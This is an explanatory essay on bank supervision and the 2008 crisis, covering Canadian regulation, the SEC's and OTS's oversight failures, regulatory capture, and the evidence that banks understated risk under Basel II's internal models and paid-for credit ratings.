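The best statistical evidence concerns deposit funding. In *Why Are Canadian Banks More Resilient?*, Huang and Ratnovski (2009) studied which pre-crisis balance-sheet features predicted trouble at the 72 largest commercial banks in the OECD. Their shorter account, *Why have Canadian banks been more resilient*, lists three: equity below 4% of assets, too few easily sold assets, and heavy use of wholesale funding in place of deposits. The ratio of deposits to total assets was the most robust predictor. Canadian banks resembled their foreign peers in most respects, but they were in the top quarter for deposit funding.

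OSFI can take little credit for that. Ratnovski and Huang attribute it to national branch networks, which offered households every service in one place, and to slower growth than at American banks, which meant Canadian banks had less lending to fund from other sources. Dickson conceded after the crisis that OSFI's framework for assessing liquidity needed to "come up a notch".

The study's evidence is limited because few of its 72 banks were Canadian, and because banks that rely on deposits may also be cautious in ways the ratios don't measure. The IMF's *Canada* (2009) put more weight on capital, noting that most banks with critically low capital at the end of 2006 later saw their share value fall dramatically. The two findings are compatible if capital mattered most for banks that had very little of it, which are the banks a leverage cap is meant to constrain.

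Bordo, Redish and Rockoff (2011), in *Why didn't Canada have a banking crisis in 2008*, trace the difference between Canada and the United States to the early nineteenth century. Canada developed a few large banks, which eventually absorbed the mortgage market and investment banking, and a single regulator oversaw them. The weaker, fragmented American system allowed investment banks and money market funds to grow outside it, under several competing regulators.

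Concentration can explain more of Canada's record than OSFI's supervision can, because no Canadian bank collapsed in the Great Depression, more than fifty years before OSFI existed. But concentration cannot be enough to prevent bank failures, since Britain also had a few dominant banks and a single regulator for commercial and investment banking, and RBS still failed.

Canadian policy also kept the large banks from buying one another. In 1998 the government refused to let four of them merge into two, and ownership rules protected them from takeover. Some analysts think this spared them the risks that much larger global banks took on. The IMF reports a suggestion that the banks accepted strict supervision in return for their protected and profitable position. If so, OSFI's informal methods depended on a bargain that a regulator in a more open market could not offer, and that bargain may have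 hurt customers by weakening competition.

Mortgages were safer too. Borrowers who put down less than 20% needed mortgage insurance, usually from the government-owned Canada Mortgage and Housing Corporation. Mortgage interest was not tax-deductible, so households had less reason to borrow heavily. In most provinces, a bank could also pursue a defaulting borrower for any shortfall after selling the house. Dickson told Institutional Investor (Buerkle, *Julie Dickson*) that banks had to hold so little capital against insured loans that they had very little incentive to package and sell them.

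The insurance also made the banks' capital ratios look stronger. Loans with a full government guarantee had a risk weight of zero, so a Canadian bank could report a high risk-weighted ratio while borrowing heavily. The government had also loosened the mortgage rules in the mid-2000s, eventually insuring 40-year loans, before it began tightening them in 2008. Canada had no long slump in house prices, so the crisis didn't test how the banks would cope with one.

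Canada's banks needed no government capital, but they did receive public help. The government offered to guarantee their borrowing, although none of them used the offer. From October 2008 it also bought about C$69 billion of insured mortgages from lenders, and the Bank of Canada's emergency lending peaked at roughly C$40 billion. The mortgage purchases added little credit risk for taxpayers, who already backed the insurance, but they gave the banks cash when other funding was scarce, which is the kind of help a solvent bank needs in a panic.

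### What one country can show

Canada is a counterexample to the claim that principles-based regulation leads to bank failures, but much weaker evidence that it prevents them. Canadian and British banks differed in their funding, mortgages, capital targets, freedom to merge and how closely officials checked the banks' work, so comparing the two countries cannot show which differences mattered. Dickson argued in *Too Focused On The Rules* (2010) that daily supervision mattered as much as rules, but she also found it "challenging to say with certainty" why Canada had done better.

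Canada was also a mixed case, because its regulator, OSFI, called itself principles-based but set numerical limits on the risks that mattered most. The informal system may have helped, because OSFI could ask for more capital than the international minimum without waiting for new legislation, and banks complied. If so, OSFI's discretion was useful largely because it let the regulator set strict numerical requirements early.

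The regime has faced smaller tests since. In 2017 savers rushed to withdraw money from Home Capital, a mortgage lender whose main subsidiary OSFI supervised, after a securities regulator accused it of misleading investors. Home Capital survived with an expensive credit line from a pension fund and an investment from Berkshire Hathaway. The run showed that some deposits are much less stable than those of the big banks. In 2024 TD, one of the six largest banks, pleaded guilty in the United States to failures in its anti-money-laundering controls and agreed to pay about US$3 billion. The failures did not threaten TD's solvency, but they were serious failures of the internal controls on which a reliance-based supervisor depends.

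The IMF's *Canada* (2025) found that the largest deposit-takers could stay above their minimum capital in a severe downturn. It judged OSFI's framework sound but recommended more frequent and deeper reviews, including of the models banks use to calculate their own capital requirements. A shortage of resources had affected OSFI's supervision of credit and interest rate risk, and the finance minister still had to approve OSFI's budget. In February 2025 OSFI indefinitely postponed further increases in the floor that limits how far banks' models can reduce their capital requirements.

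According to the IMF, OSFI replied that it would consider more intensive reviews, "mindful of the resilience evident in the Canadian financial system". Dickson had seen the danger in that argument. In *Foundations of Effective Supervision and Regulation* (2009), she warned that people learn far more from failure than from success. A supervisor that relies on banks' managers has to keep checking whether they deserve that trust, and each year without a failure makes those checks harder to justify.

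## Supervisors chosen by the firms they supervised

Large Canadian banks had no federal supervisor other than OSFI, but American firms often had a choice. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities markets, supervised the five largest investment banks as groups only because they had agreed to it. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which oversaw savings banks, depended on fees from firms that could move to another agency. By the end of September 2008, the SEC had closed its programme and the largest bank under the OTS had failed, in the biggest bank failure in American history.

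Supervisors chosen by the firms they supervise have an obvious reason to go easy on them. Showing that supervisors acted on it is harder, because supervision was also weak at agencies that banks could not leave, including Britain's FSA.

### Why the investment banks volunteered

An investment bank arranges share and bond sales for companies and trades securities. Its broker-dealer, the subsidiary that trades for customers and for the bank itself, had to register with the SEC and hold a minimum amount of liquid capital. But the broker-dealer was part of a much larger investment banking group, and no law required anyone to supervise the group as a whole. Trouble elsewhere in the group could still harm the broker-dealer, for example if the parent company took money from the broker-dealer to support another subsidiary.

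Under a 2002 European Union directive, American firms had to show that a regulator at home supervised their whole group, or face restrictions on their European business. The SEC responded by creating the Consolidated Supervised Entities (CSE) programme through its *Alternative Net Capital Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2004). A bank's parent company agreed to let the SEC examine the whole group. In return, the broker-dealer could use the bank's own statistical models to calculate its capital, which the SEC expected to cost the bank less. According to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), firms joined both for the easier capital treatment and to meet the EU requirement.

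Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley came under the SEC's direct oversight in this way. They had to report a risk-weighted capital ratio every month and warn the SEC if it fell below 10%. They also needed enough cash and easily sold securities to survive a year without new unsecured loans. An agreement between the SEC and the FSA set the minimum at $5 billion for Bear Stearns, the smallest firm, and $10 billion for each of the others.

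The programme depended on the banks' continued consent. SEC officials told the inspector general that the banks' right to leave created tension whenever the SEC wanted to impose stricter requirements. A bank that left would have lost its capital treatment and faced its problem in Europe again, so the SEC had some bargaining power. But it could not simply give the banks orders as it could a broker-dealer.

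### Bear Stearns under the SEC

About 13 people, in teams of three, monitored the five groups, mostly through regular meetings with the banks' risk managers. Another seven carried out inspections, and their office had no head. Even the FSA's depleted RBS team was larger than one of the monitoring teams.

In March 2007 the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, decided to move responsibility for inspecting the groups to the division that monitored them. The SEC Office of Inspector General found that, by mid-September 2008, that division had not completed any inspections. The SEC had also admitted four of the five banks to the programme before its staff finished inspecting them.

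Bear Stearns had an unusually large share of its assets in mortgage securities. Before it joined the SEC's supervision program in November 2005, SEC staff knew that these holdings had been growing for years and had exceeded the bank's own limits. They also learned that its risk managers were short-staffed, sometimes lacked expertise in mortgage securities, and sat so close to the traders that their independence was in doubt. The staff often discussed such risks with the bank but did not make it reduce its mortgage holdings or its borrowing. The inspector general found no record that the staff had discussed with Bear Stearns what would happen if the mortgage market collapsed.

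The bank reported meeting every capital and liquidity requirement until it failed. In early March 2008 it had $21 billion of liquid assets, more than four times its minimum. During the week of 10 March, rumours spread that it was short of cash, and its lenders stopped renewing even loans secured on safe collateral. On 14 March it needed emergency money from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and two days later JPMorgan agreed to buy it. The final price was $10 a share, down from a share price of $158 within the previous year.

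In its liquidity test, the SEC had assumed that a bank with good collateral could always borrow against it. The SEC later pointed out that other regulators had assumed the same. By late 2006, Bear Stearns was also using a 60-day test that counted only its existing credit lines, and it was trying to persuade lenders to commit to longer secured loans. The bank therefore had a more realistic view of this risk than the SEC did, although its precautions were not enough.

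Albert Kyle, a finance professor who advised the inspector general, found no sign that the SEC required or pressed Bear Stearns to raise more capital before March 2008. SEC staff acted as though they had no mandate to ask for more once the firm's capital ratio was above 10%. Yet under the international standards the SEC used, supervisors were supposed to demand extra capital from riskier banks. OSFI routinely asked Canadian banks for more than the minimum.

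Another part of the SEC, which reviews companies' public accounts, asked Bear Stearns about its exposure to subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with weak credit. The answer was due on 12 October 2007, but after several extensions the bank replied on 31 January 2008. The SEC's second reviewer finished checking the reply on 2 April, more than two weeks after the bank collapsed.

The inspector general did not claim that better supervision would have saved Bear Stearns. The SEC division that ran the programme called the report fundamentally flawed, although it had accepted 20 of the 23 recommendations addressed to it. The division's staff did catch some errors by comparing how the five banks handled the same kinds of business, and four of the banks had to correct their capital calculations.

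SEC Chairman Cox closed the CSE programme on 26 September 2008. In *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), he said recent months had made it "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work". He argued that the banks' freedom to withdraw had weakened the programme's mandate. By then the programme had no banks left to supervise, because Lehman Brothers was bankrupt, Merrill Lynch had agreed to a sale, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were moving to the Federal Reserve's supervision.

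Cox's explanation fits the SEC's reluctance to demand more capital or fewer mortgages, since either demand might have led a bank to leave the program. It doesn't explain why the inspections were unfinished, because the banks had already consented to them, and some bank staff told the inspector general they would have found the results useful.

### Did the 2004 rule let leverage soar?

Many accounts of the crisis blame the programme for letting the big broker-dealers borrow too much. In August 2008 Lee Pickard, a former SEC official, wrote that broker-dealers had once been limited to debts of about 12 times their net capital, and that under the traditional rules the big firms could not have borrowed so much without raising more capital. Newspapers and several well-known economists took up the story. The popular version is that the SEC abolished a 12-to-1 limit in 2004 and that Bear Stearns's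 leverage then rose to 33 to 1.

That version confuses two calculations. A broker-dealer first worked out the minimum net capital it needed. Limits on debt, including the 12-to-1 figure, were part of this step, and the SEC did not change them in 2004. The broker-dealer then worked out how much net capital it actually had. From its net worth, it subtracted assets it could not sell quickly, and then a percentage of the value of its securities, called a haircut, to allow for a fall in their price. The 2004 rule let banks in the programme calculate the haircuts with their own models.

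Even so, smaller haircuts can permit more borrowing. Take an invented broker-dealer with a minimum requirement of 4 and capital of 10 before haircuts.

| | Standard haircuts | Haircuts 40% smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Capital before haircuts | 10 | 10 |
| Haircuts on current holdings | 5 | 3 |
| Net capital | 5 | 7 |
| Growth in holdings before net capital falls to 4 | 20% | 100% |

With standard haircuts, the firm can increase its holdings by a fifth before it reaches the minimum. With the smaller haircuts, it can double them. If it borrows to do so, its leverage rises sharply even though the formal limit is the same. The 40% is the SEC's estimate of the average reduction, which *What Did the SEC Really Do in 2004?* (Kwak, 2012) quotes from the rule.

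SEC staff gave their defence in a letter published in *Financial Markets Regulation* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. They wrote that each broker-dealer in the programme had to alert the SEC if its capital before haircuts fell below $5 billion, about what these firms already held, and that this capital stayed fairly stable after the banks joined and rose considerably in some cases. If so, the broker-dealers did not use their new freedom to run capital down.

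The 33-to-1 figure compares a whole group's assets with its shareholders' equity, and before 2004 the SEC had set no capital requirement for the groups. GAO took the same ratio for four of the five banks from their annual reports.

| Assets divided by equity | 1998 | 2003 | 2004 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 34.5 | 18.7 | 21.2 | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Lehman Brothers | 28.4 | 23.7 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 30.7 |
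| Merrill Lynch | 30.9 | 17.2 | 21.8 | 21.6 | 31.9 |
| Morgan Stanley | 22.5 | 24.2 | 27.5 | 31.7 | 33.4 |

Three of the four banks were more leveraged in 1998 than in 2006. The economist Andrew Lo used these facts to argue that the popular story was wrong and that experts had repeated it because it suited what they already believed. The timing also counts against the story, because leverage rose at all four banks during 2004, before the programme was running, and Merrill Lynch's was no higher in 2006 than in 2004.

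Kwak replied to Lo that the SEC had changed how firms counted the capital they set against the limit, though not the limit itself, and that this was the change Pickard had been talking about. Kwak also thought 1998 was a poor benchmark because the near-collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management frightened regulators that year. Leverage rose at every bank between 2004 and 2007, but Kwak accepted that nobody can tell how much the rule contributed. On this evidence, the popular claim is wrong. The more modest claim that the rule made some extra borrowing possible is plausible but unproven.

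The stronger criticism is that the SEC set no limit on leverage when it began supervising whole groups, although American commercial banks and Canadian banks both had one. SEC staff told GAO that a simple leverage limit treats every asset as equally risky and encourages banks to move risks off their balance sheets. OSFI dealt with the first problem by using a leverage cap and risk weights together. The SEC would have had to persuade five firms that had volunteered for supervision to accept such a cap, and a strict one would have forced them to shrink or raise capital.

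### The Office of Thrift Supervision

The OTS was part of the US Treasury. Congress created it in 1989, after hundreds of savings banks, known as thrifts, had failed. It paid its staff from fees it charged thrifts according to their size. A thrift could apply to become an ordinary bank and pay its fees to another regulator, and an ordinary bank could apply to become a thrift.

In March 2007 Countrywide, then the country's largest mortgage lender, left the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). It said it moved because the OTS had experience with mortgages. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, found that Countrywide had also noted in an internal paper that the OTS was less intrusive than the Federal Reserve in supervising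 parent companies. But Countrywide had made many of its worst loans before the move, so the change of regulator cannot explain most of its losses.

Washington Mutual was the OTS's largest thrift and provided 12% to 15% of its fee income between 2003 and 2008. From 2005 the bank deliberately expanded its riskier mortgage lending. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), a report by the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that OTS examiners recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank between 2004 and 2008, but that for most of that time the agency relied on the bank's managers to correct them. Until February 2008 the OTS gave Washington Mutual a CAMELS rating of 2, on a scale from 1 for the soundest banks to 5 for those closest to failure.

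The Senate investigators also found that the OTS obstructed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and would have had to pay depositors if the bank's assets fell short. The OTS refused FDIC examiners access to data and loan files and resisted their calls for tougher action. In an email, the OTS's director, John Reich, called Washington Mutual "my largest constituent". The bank failed on 25 September 2008 with about $300 billion in assets. JPMorgan bought it the same day, at no cost to the insurance fund.

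The OTS's examiners had found the problems, as SEC staff had at Bear Stearns and Federal Reserve supervisors would at Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, but their superiors did not turn the findings into orders. One OTS official admitted in an email that it had been hard to justify more than constant nagging while the bank was not suffering real losses. This suggests that fees were not the only cause of inaction, and that supervisors find it hard to restrain a profitable bank whoever pays them.

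IndyMac, a Californian mortgage lender, failed in July 2008. The FDIC first estimated that the failure would cost the insurance fund $4 billion to $8 billion, and later raised the estimate to about $10.7 billion. GAO reports that the Treasury's inspector general criticised the OTS for rating IndyMac satisfactory from 2001 to 2007 despite concerns about its capital, loans, management and liquidity. The OTS also acted late when the bank's capital first appeared to fall below the required level, although the law specified what supervisors must do in that case.

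The inspector general also found that an OTS regional director had allowed IndyMac to count $18 million that its parent company put into the bank in May 2008 as if it had arrived by 31 March. This kept the bank's reported capital ratio for the first quarter above 10%, the threshold for the "well capitalised" category. If the ratio had fallen below that, IndyMac would have needed the FDIC's permission to take deposits through brokers, an important source of its funding. The 10% threshold was precise, but it could restrain IndyMac only if the official applying it was willing to enforce it.

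The main risks at the insurer American International Group (AIG) were well outside the OTS's expertise. Because AIG owned a small savings bank, the OTS supervised the entire group, which had about $1 trillion in assets. Like the investment banks, AIG used this supervision to satisfy the European directive. According to GAO, the OTS set no minimum capital ratio for the parent companies of thrifts because they varied too much, and instead judged each one's capital against its risks.

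That approach required the OTS to understand AIG's risks. A London-based subsidiary had sold credit default swaps, contracts that work like insurance, on tens of billions of dollars of securities backed partly by subprime mortgages. As the securities lost value, AIG had to hand over cash as collateral. On 16 September 2008 the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion. Reich later told the crisis commission that as late as that month he had no idea how much AIG owed on its swaps.

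Dependence on fees gave the OTS a motive for leniency in all four cases, but that doesn't prove it was lenient for that reason. The OCC depended on fees too. The law also required most of a thrift's lending to be related to housing, so the OTS would have had many failures in a housing collapse even with excellent supervisors. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture also requires evidence that the industry caused the shift in policy. The closest evidence is Countrywide's choice of a less intrusive supervisor, and the backdating at IndyMac shows that an official bent a rule for a bank. Neither proves that the OTS as a whole set its policy to keep its customers.

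Congress nevertheless abolished the OTS in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and divided its work among the OCC, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve. The act also restricts banks under a formal enforcement order from changing regulator, which removed the easiest way for troubled banks to escape a strict one. But it left the OCC's fees in place, so the agency still has a financial interest in keeping healthy banks under its supervision.

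### Two examiners for the same bank

Comparing failure rates between agencies is a poor way to measure leniency, because weak banks may choose lenient supervisors. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) avoids this problem by comparing different examiners' ratings of the same bank. For many state-chartered banks, the state regulator alternates examinations with a federal one, either the FDIC or the Federal Reserve. The schedule is fixed in advance, so a bank cannot pick its examiner for a particular year. Both regulators use the CAMELS scale, so if their ratings of the same bank regularly differ, the difference is likely to come from the examiners.

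Federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did, and state examiners partly reversed these downgrades at their next turn. Under federal examiners, banks reported more bad loans, lower profits and higher capital ratios. Stricter ratings are not necessarily more accurate, but the study also found that where state examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones, more banks failed and banks were less likely to repay government crisis aid.

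The four economists then looked for the cause and found that state regulators seemed to give more weight to the local economy, perhaps because a harsh rating can reduce lending in the area. Some state regulators also had fewer resources. The economists found no support for explanations based on officials' self-interest, including the most familiar explanation for leniency, the hope of a job in banking. Their study is the best evidence that supervisors can apply identical standards very differently.

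### The revolving door

That explanation is a bargain, usually unspoken, in which an official goes easy on a bank and the bank later offers a job. Many officials do move into the industry, but that alone does not show how they behaved beforehand. Banks may instead hire former examiners for their knowledge of the rules. An ambitious examiner would then have reason to become expert and perhaps to be strict, since strictness demonstrates skill and makes compliance advice more valuable.

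Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) tested these readings in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*. They used a large set of public CVs to trace the careers of federal and state bank regulators, and compared their moves with enforcement in each state. Both arrivals at the agencies and departures to the private sector were higher when enforcement was intense. If banks rewarded leniency, more officials would be expected to leave for industry jobs when enforcement was light. More officials also left during economic booms, and better-educated officials stayed for shorter periods.

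The authors think expertise explains this better than a bargain does, and call their explanation "regulatory schooling". Under this explanation, officials may still favour complicated rules because mastering them raises their own market value. The data cannot show what a particular examiner did for a future employer. A bank facing tough enforcement might also hire former officials for their contacts as well as their knowledge, which would produce the same pattern.

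In *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, Shive and Forster (2017) studied what happened when financial firms hired people from regulatory agencies. Share prices tended to rise when a firm announced such a hire, and measures of the firm's risk tended to fall afterwards. The rise in share prices could reflect the recruit's contacts or knowledge, since investors would welcome both. The fall in risk is better explained by knowledge, because a firm that had gained protection from its regulator could be expected to take more risk. However, a firm may hire a former regulator because it has already decided to be more careful, and its later caution is weak evidence of how that person treated it while in office.

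These findings don't rule out individual bargains, and researchers would struggle to detect a few serious ones among thousands of ordinary career moves. But the statistical evidence supports the expertise explanation more than the usual suspicion of the revolving door suggests.

### Deference at the New York Fed

There is better evidence for a form of capture that doesn't depend on supervisors hoping for jobs at the banks. In 2009 William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor and former banker, to examine why its supervisors had missed so much before the crisis. Beim and his colleagues interviewed about two dozen people, mostly inside the institution, who described deference to the banks that supervisors relied on for information. One employee told them, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." The interviewees also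 described a culture in which staff avoided conflict, feared contradicting their superiors, and sought consensus until criticisms had lost their force.

This resembles the cultural capture that Kwak described. Beim's evidence is limited because he had no comparison group and spoke to people who were explaining a disaster in hindsight. But the New York Fed's deference must have had causes other than fees or the threat of banks leaving, because it did not depend on fees from the banks it supervised and the largest banks could not easily avoid Federal Reserve supervision.

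The two kinds of leniency call for different remedies. Compulsory supervision and limits on changing regulator stop a bank from threatening to leave, but they don't change the judgment of an examiner who has come to share its managers' view of risk. Since 2005 federal law has barred examiners from working for a bank for one year after leaving their agency if they were that bank's senior examiner for at least two months of their final year. That may prevent the most blatant trades of leniency for a job, though if banks mainly pay for expertise it also makes good examiners harder to recruit. Sending in an examiner from another agency deals more directly with deference. The state banks that Agarwal and colleagues studied already had examiners from two agencies, so a lenient rating from one could last only until the other's next visit.

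## Capital set by banks' own models and paid ratings

A minimum capital ratio should bind a bank even when a lenient examiner excuses its weak loans, but it can only do so if the bank has little control over the figures in the ratio. In June 2004 the Basel Committee agreed a new international standard, Basel II, which gave much of that control to banks and to credit rating agencies, whose fees come from the issuers of the securities they rate.

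### From fixed weights to estimates

The first international standard, Basel I (1988), sorted assets into a few groups with fixed weights between 0% and 100%. Company loans had a weight of 100%, whether the borrower was a profitable manufacturer or a failing restaurant chain. Basel II changed the weights but kept the Basel Committee's minimum for total capital:

required capital = 8% × risk-weighted assets

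Under Basel I, a bank needed €800,000 of capital for a €10 million company loan, however risky the company was. Riskier companies pay more interest, so this flat risk weight rewarded banks for the lending that regulators most wanted to limit.

Basel II tied the weights to risk, and the Basel Committee offered two methods of measuring it. In the standardised approach, the weight on a company loan depended on the company's credit rating. It was 20% for the best ratings (AAA to AA−), 50% for A ratings, 100% for BBB and BB, and 150% for anything lower. Loans to unrated companies stayed at 100%.

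Under the internal ratings-based approach, a bank with its supervisor's permission used its own statistical models to estimate each borrower's probability of default (PD), the chance that the borrower would fail to pay within a year. In the advanced version, the bank also estimated the loss given default (LGD), the share of the loan it would lose if the borrower defaulted. The argument for this was sensible, since a bank knows far more about its borrowers than a committee in Basel does, but the bank also saved money if its estimates were low.

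### What half a percentage point is worth

The bank's estimates go into a formula that the bank cannot change. The Basel Committee set out the reasoning behind it in *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions*. The bank should have enough capital to survive all but the worst year in a thousand. For a company loan, the capital needed per euro lent is:

capital = LGD × (bad-year default rate − PD) × maturity adjustment

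The formula subtracts PD because banks should cover ordinary losses from interest and provisions. The maturity adjustment raises the requirement for longer loans. The bad-year default rate is the share of similar borrowers that would fail in that very bad year:

bad-year default rate = N[(G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)]

Here N is the cumulative normal distribution, G is its inverse, and R measures how closely borrowers' fortunes move together. The Committee fixed R between 12% and 24% for large companies, depending on PD. The weight is the capital per euro divided by 8%.

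The example is a €10 million loan with a loss given default (LGD) of 45% and a maturity of two and a half years. The risk weights below come from the Basel Committee's *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019), and the other figures follow from the formulas.

| Estimated PD | 1% | 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Bad-year default rate | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| Risk weight | 92.32% | 69.61% |
| Risk-weighted assets | €9.23 million | €6.96 million |
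| Required capital | €739,000 | €557,000 |

Halving the estimated probability of default reduces the required capital by about €182,000, or a quarter, even though the borrower hasn't changed. The percentage reduction is larger for safer borrowers. Cutting the estimate from 0.1% to 0.05% lowers the risk weight by 34%, while cutting it from 10% to 5% lowers it by 22%.

An official would find it hard to prove that the lower estimate was wrong. Suppose a bank has 200 such borrowers, each with a true PD of 1%, and reports 0.5%. It predicts one default a year when it should predict two. If defaults are independent, the bank still has about a 40% chance of seeing one or none in a given year, which would seem to support its figure. Real defaults cluster in recessions, so a bank's estimates can look right for years before they turn out badly wrong.

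### German loans under both approaches

Germany introduced Basel II in stages, which gave economists a good way to test whether banks understated risk in their estimates. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million for 2008 to 2012. Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, 45 applied to use internal models, and they accounted for about half the loans. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans whose capital requirements depended on its own estimates and others whose requirements did not. The bank reported a probability of default for both kinds.

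Some companies borrowed from two of these banks when only one had moved the loan to the model-based approach. Both banks estimated the company's probability of default (PD) within a year, but only one could reduce its required capital with a lower estimate. Behn and colleagues found that PDs for the same company in the same year were 22% to 29% lower when they counted towards capital. For a typical borrower, that reduced required capital by roughly an eighth to a sixth.

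The averages for the 45 banks point the same way.

| | Loans with standardised weights | Loans with weights from the bank's models |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated PD | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 1.9% and 2.6% | 2.1% and 3.0% |
| Average interest rate | 7.9% | 8.8% |

The banks charged higher interest rates on the loans they had described to supervisors as safer, which suggests they knew these loans were riskier than they had reported. If the banks had used actual default rates instead of their own estimates, their required capital for the model-based loans would have been €34.7 billion higher, an increase of 76%.

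This doesn't look like crude fraud. Banks did not lower existing borrowers' estimated probability of default when their loans moved to the new approach. The underestimates were worse for loans made after the reform than for those made just before it. The approved models were better than the others at distinguishing good borrowers from bad ones, but they underestimated the overall level of defaults. Before approving a model, supervisors examined it and required the bank to have used it internally for at least three years.

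Behn and colleagues liken the result to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. The bias was larger at banks short of capital and in the advanced version, where banks made more of the estimates themselves. Banks may instead have put forward their most optimistic models first, which would also be a way of using the rules to save capital.

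The reform also shifted lending toward large banks. The models were so expensive to run that only large banks adopted them, and those banks increased their lending by about 9% relative to banks that kept the standardised weights. The reform was meant to match capital to risk, but it also gave a cost advantage to the banks whose failure would do the most damage.

### Several banks, one borrower

American data show more clearly which banks report low figures. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, studied 14,870 syndicated loans, in which several banks each lend a part. They compared the default probabilities that 15 large banks reported to regulators between 2010 and 2013 with the median estimate for each loan. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. The difference between the estimates of a weakly and a strongly capitalised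 bank could reach one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted assets for a typical loan by a third.

The pattern remained when Plosser and Santos allowed for permanent differences between banks, so it also appeared as a given bank's own capital rose or fell. It therefore did not arise simply because some banks were run by optimists, who would both hold less capital and expect fewer defaults. It was concentrated in loans to privately held companies, about which outsiders know less. The weaker banks' estimates also explained the interest rates they charged less well, which suggests that these banks left out things they knew about their borrowers. Some of the 15 banks were still on a trial run, in which their models did not yet set their capital, so their incentive was less direct.

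Much of the disagreement between banks may be honest. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, also found that nine large American banks assigned widely differing PDs to the same loans, but only a few banks were consistently high or low. Random disagreement is less worrying than bias, because a bank's errors partly cancel out across its loans. But two banks with the same loans can still have different capital requirements.

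The Basel Committee tested this in 2013 by comparing how 32 large banks assessed the same borrowers. Differences in the banks' estimates could move an outlying bank's capital ratio by as much as two percentage points above or below a 10% benchmark, though most banks were closer to it. The Committee also compared banks' capital requirements for identical trading portfolios that year. These again varied widely, partly because of the banks' modelling choices and partly because of their supervisors' decisions.

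### Losses on the trading desk

Bad estimates are easier to catch on a trading desk, because the losses arrive within days instead of years. Banks measure trading risk with value at risk (VaR), usually the daily loss they expect to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. To set capital requirements, regulators multiply a ten-day version of this figure by at least three. They also count breaches, the days when the loss exceeded the bank's VaR. The multiplier starts to rise if there are more than four breaches in a year, and it reaches four at ten breaches.

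Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected 497 quarterly observations from some of the largest banks in America, Europe and Canada between 2002 and 2013. An accurate model should produce 0.63 breaches a quarter. The average over the whole sample was close to that, at 0.54, but it was 0.09 in 2002–2006 and 1.52 in 2007–2009. The models overstated risk in the calm years and badly understated it in the crisis.

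The crisis surprised everyone, so these figures alone are weak evidence of banks' motives. But when a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had on average 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter, after allowing for conditions that affected all banks at the time. A bank that takes more risk and reports it accurately should have no more breaches than before, because its VaR rises too.

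Banks just over the limit of four breaches in the past year had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just under it. Begley and colleagues argue that a bank over the limit already faces much of the extra scrutiny and so has less to lose from further breaches, whereas the quality of its model is unlikely to change abruptly at the limit. Bad models could still explain part of the gap, since a model that has produced five breaches will probably produce more.

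The penalty is also weak. Suppose a bank's true ten-day VaR is €100 million. If it reports that figure and has few breaches, it needs €300 million of capital. If it reports €70 million and is penalised with the highest multiplier, it needs €280 million, still less than if it had reported the true figure. Supervisors can also make the bank repair its model, which may be a stronger deterrent than the multiplier. But by then the bank may have spent months with too little capital, possibly during a crisis.

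### Ratings that issuers pay for

Credit ratings, unlike a bank's own models, come from outside the bank. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch dominate the business. The company that issues a bond pays for its rating and wants a high one because that lowers its borrowing costs. Investors want an accurate rating but read it for free. An agency's main reason to be strict is to protect its reputation, because issuers will not pay for ratings that investors ignore.

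This restraint seems to have been weak for collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO is a pool of debts in which claims are sold in layers called tranches. The bottom tranche takes the first losses, so the top tranche can be much safer than the average debt in the pool. The rating agency decides how much of the CDO can have its highest rating, AAA.

Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, used data from one of the three agencies on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. They compared the share of each CDO that the agency's main model would have allowed as AAA with the share the agency approved. The agency approved a larger share than the model allowed in 84% of cases, and the average adjustment added 12.1 percentage points. Among the 20% of CDOs with the lowest AAA shares under the model, the model allowed an average of 42.6% and the agency approved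 69.4%.

Neither the experience of a CDO's managers nor extra protection such as insurance, which could have justified overruling the model, explained these adjustments, and CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered more downgrades. That finding also appears in the published version, Griffin and Tang (2012). The 2009 draft estimated that if the agency had followed its model and its own default standards, the AAA tranches would on average have been rated BBB. Basel II's standardised approach gave AAA tranches a risk weight of 20% and BBB tranches 100%. A bank therefore needed €1.6 million of capital for €100 million of AAA tranches, but would have needed €8 million if they had been rated BBB.

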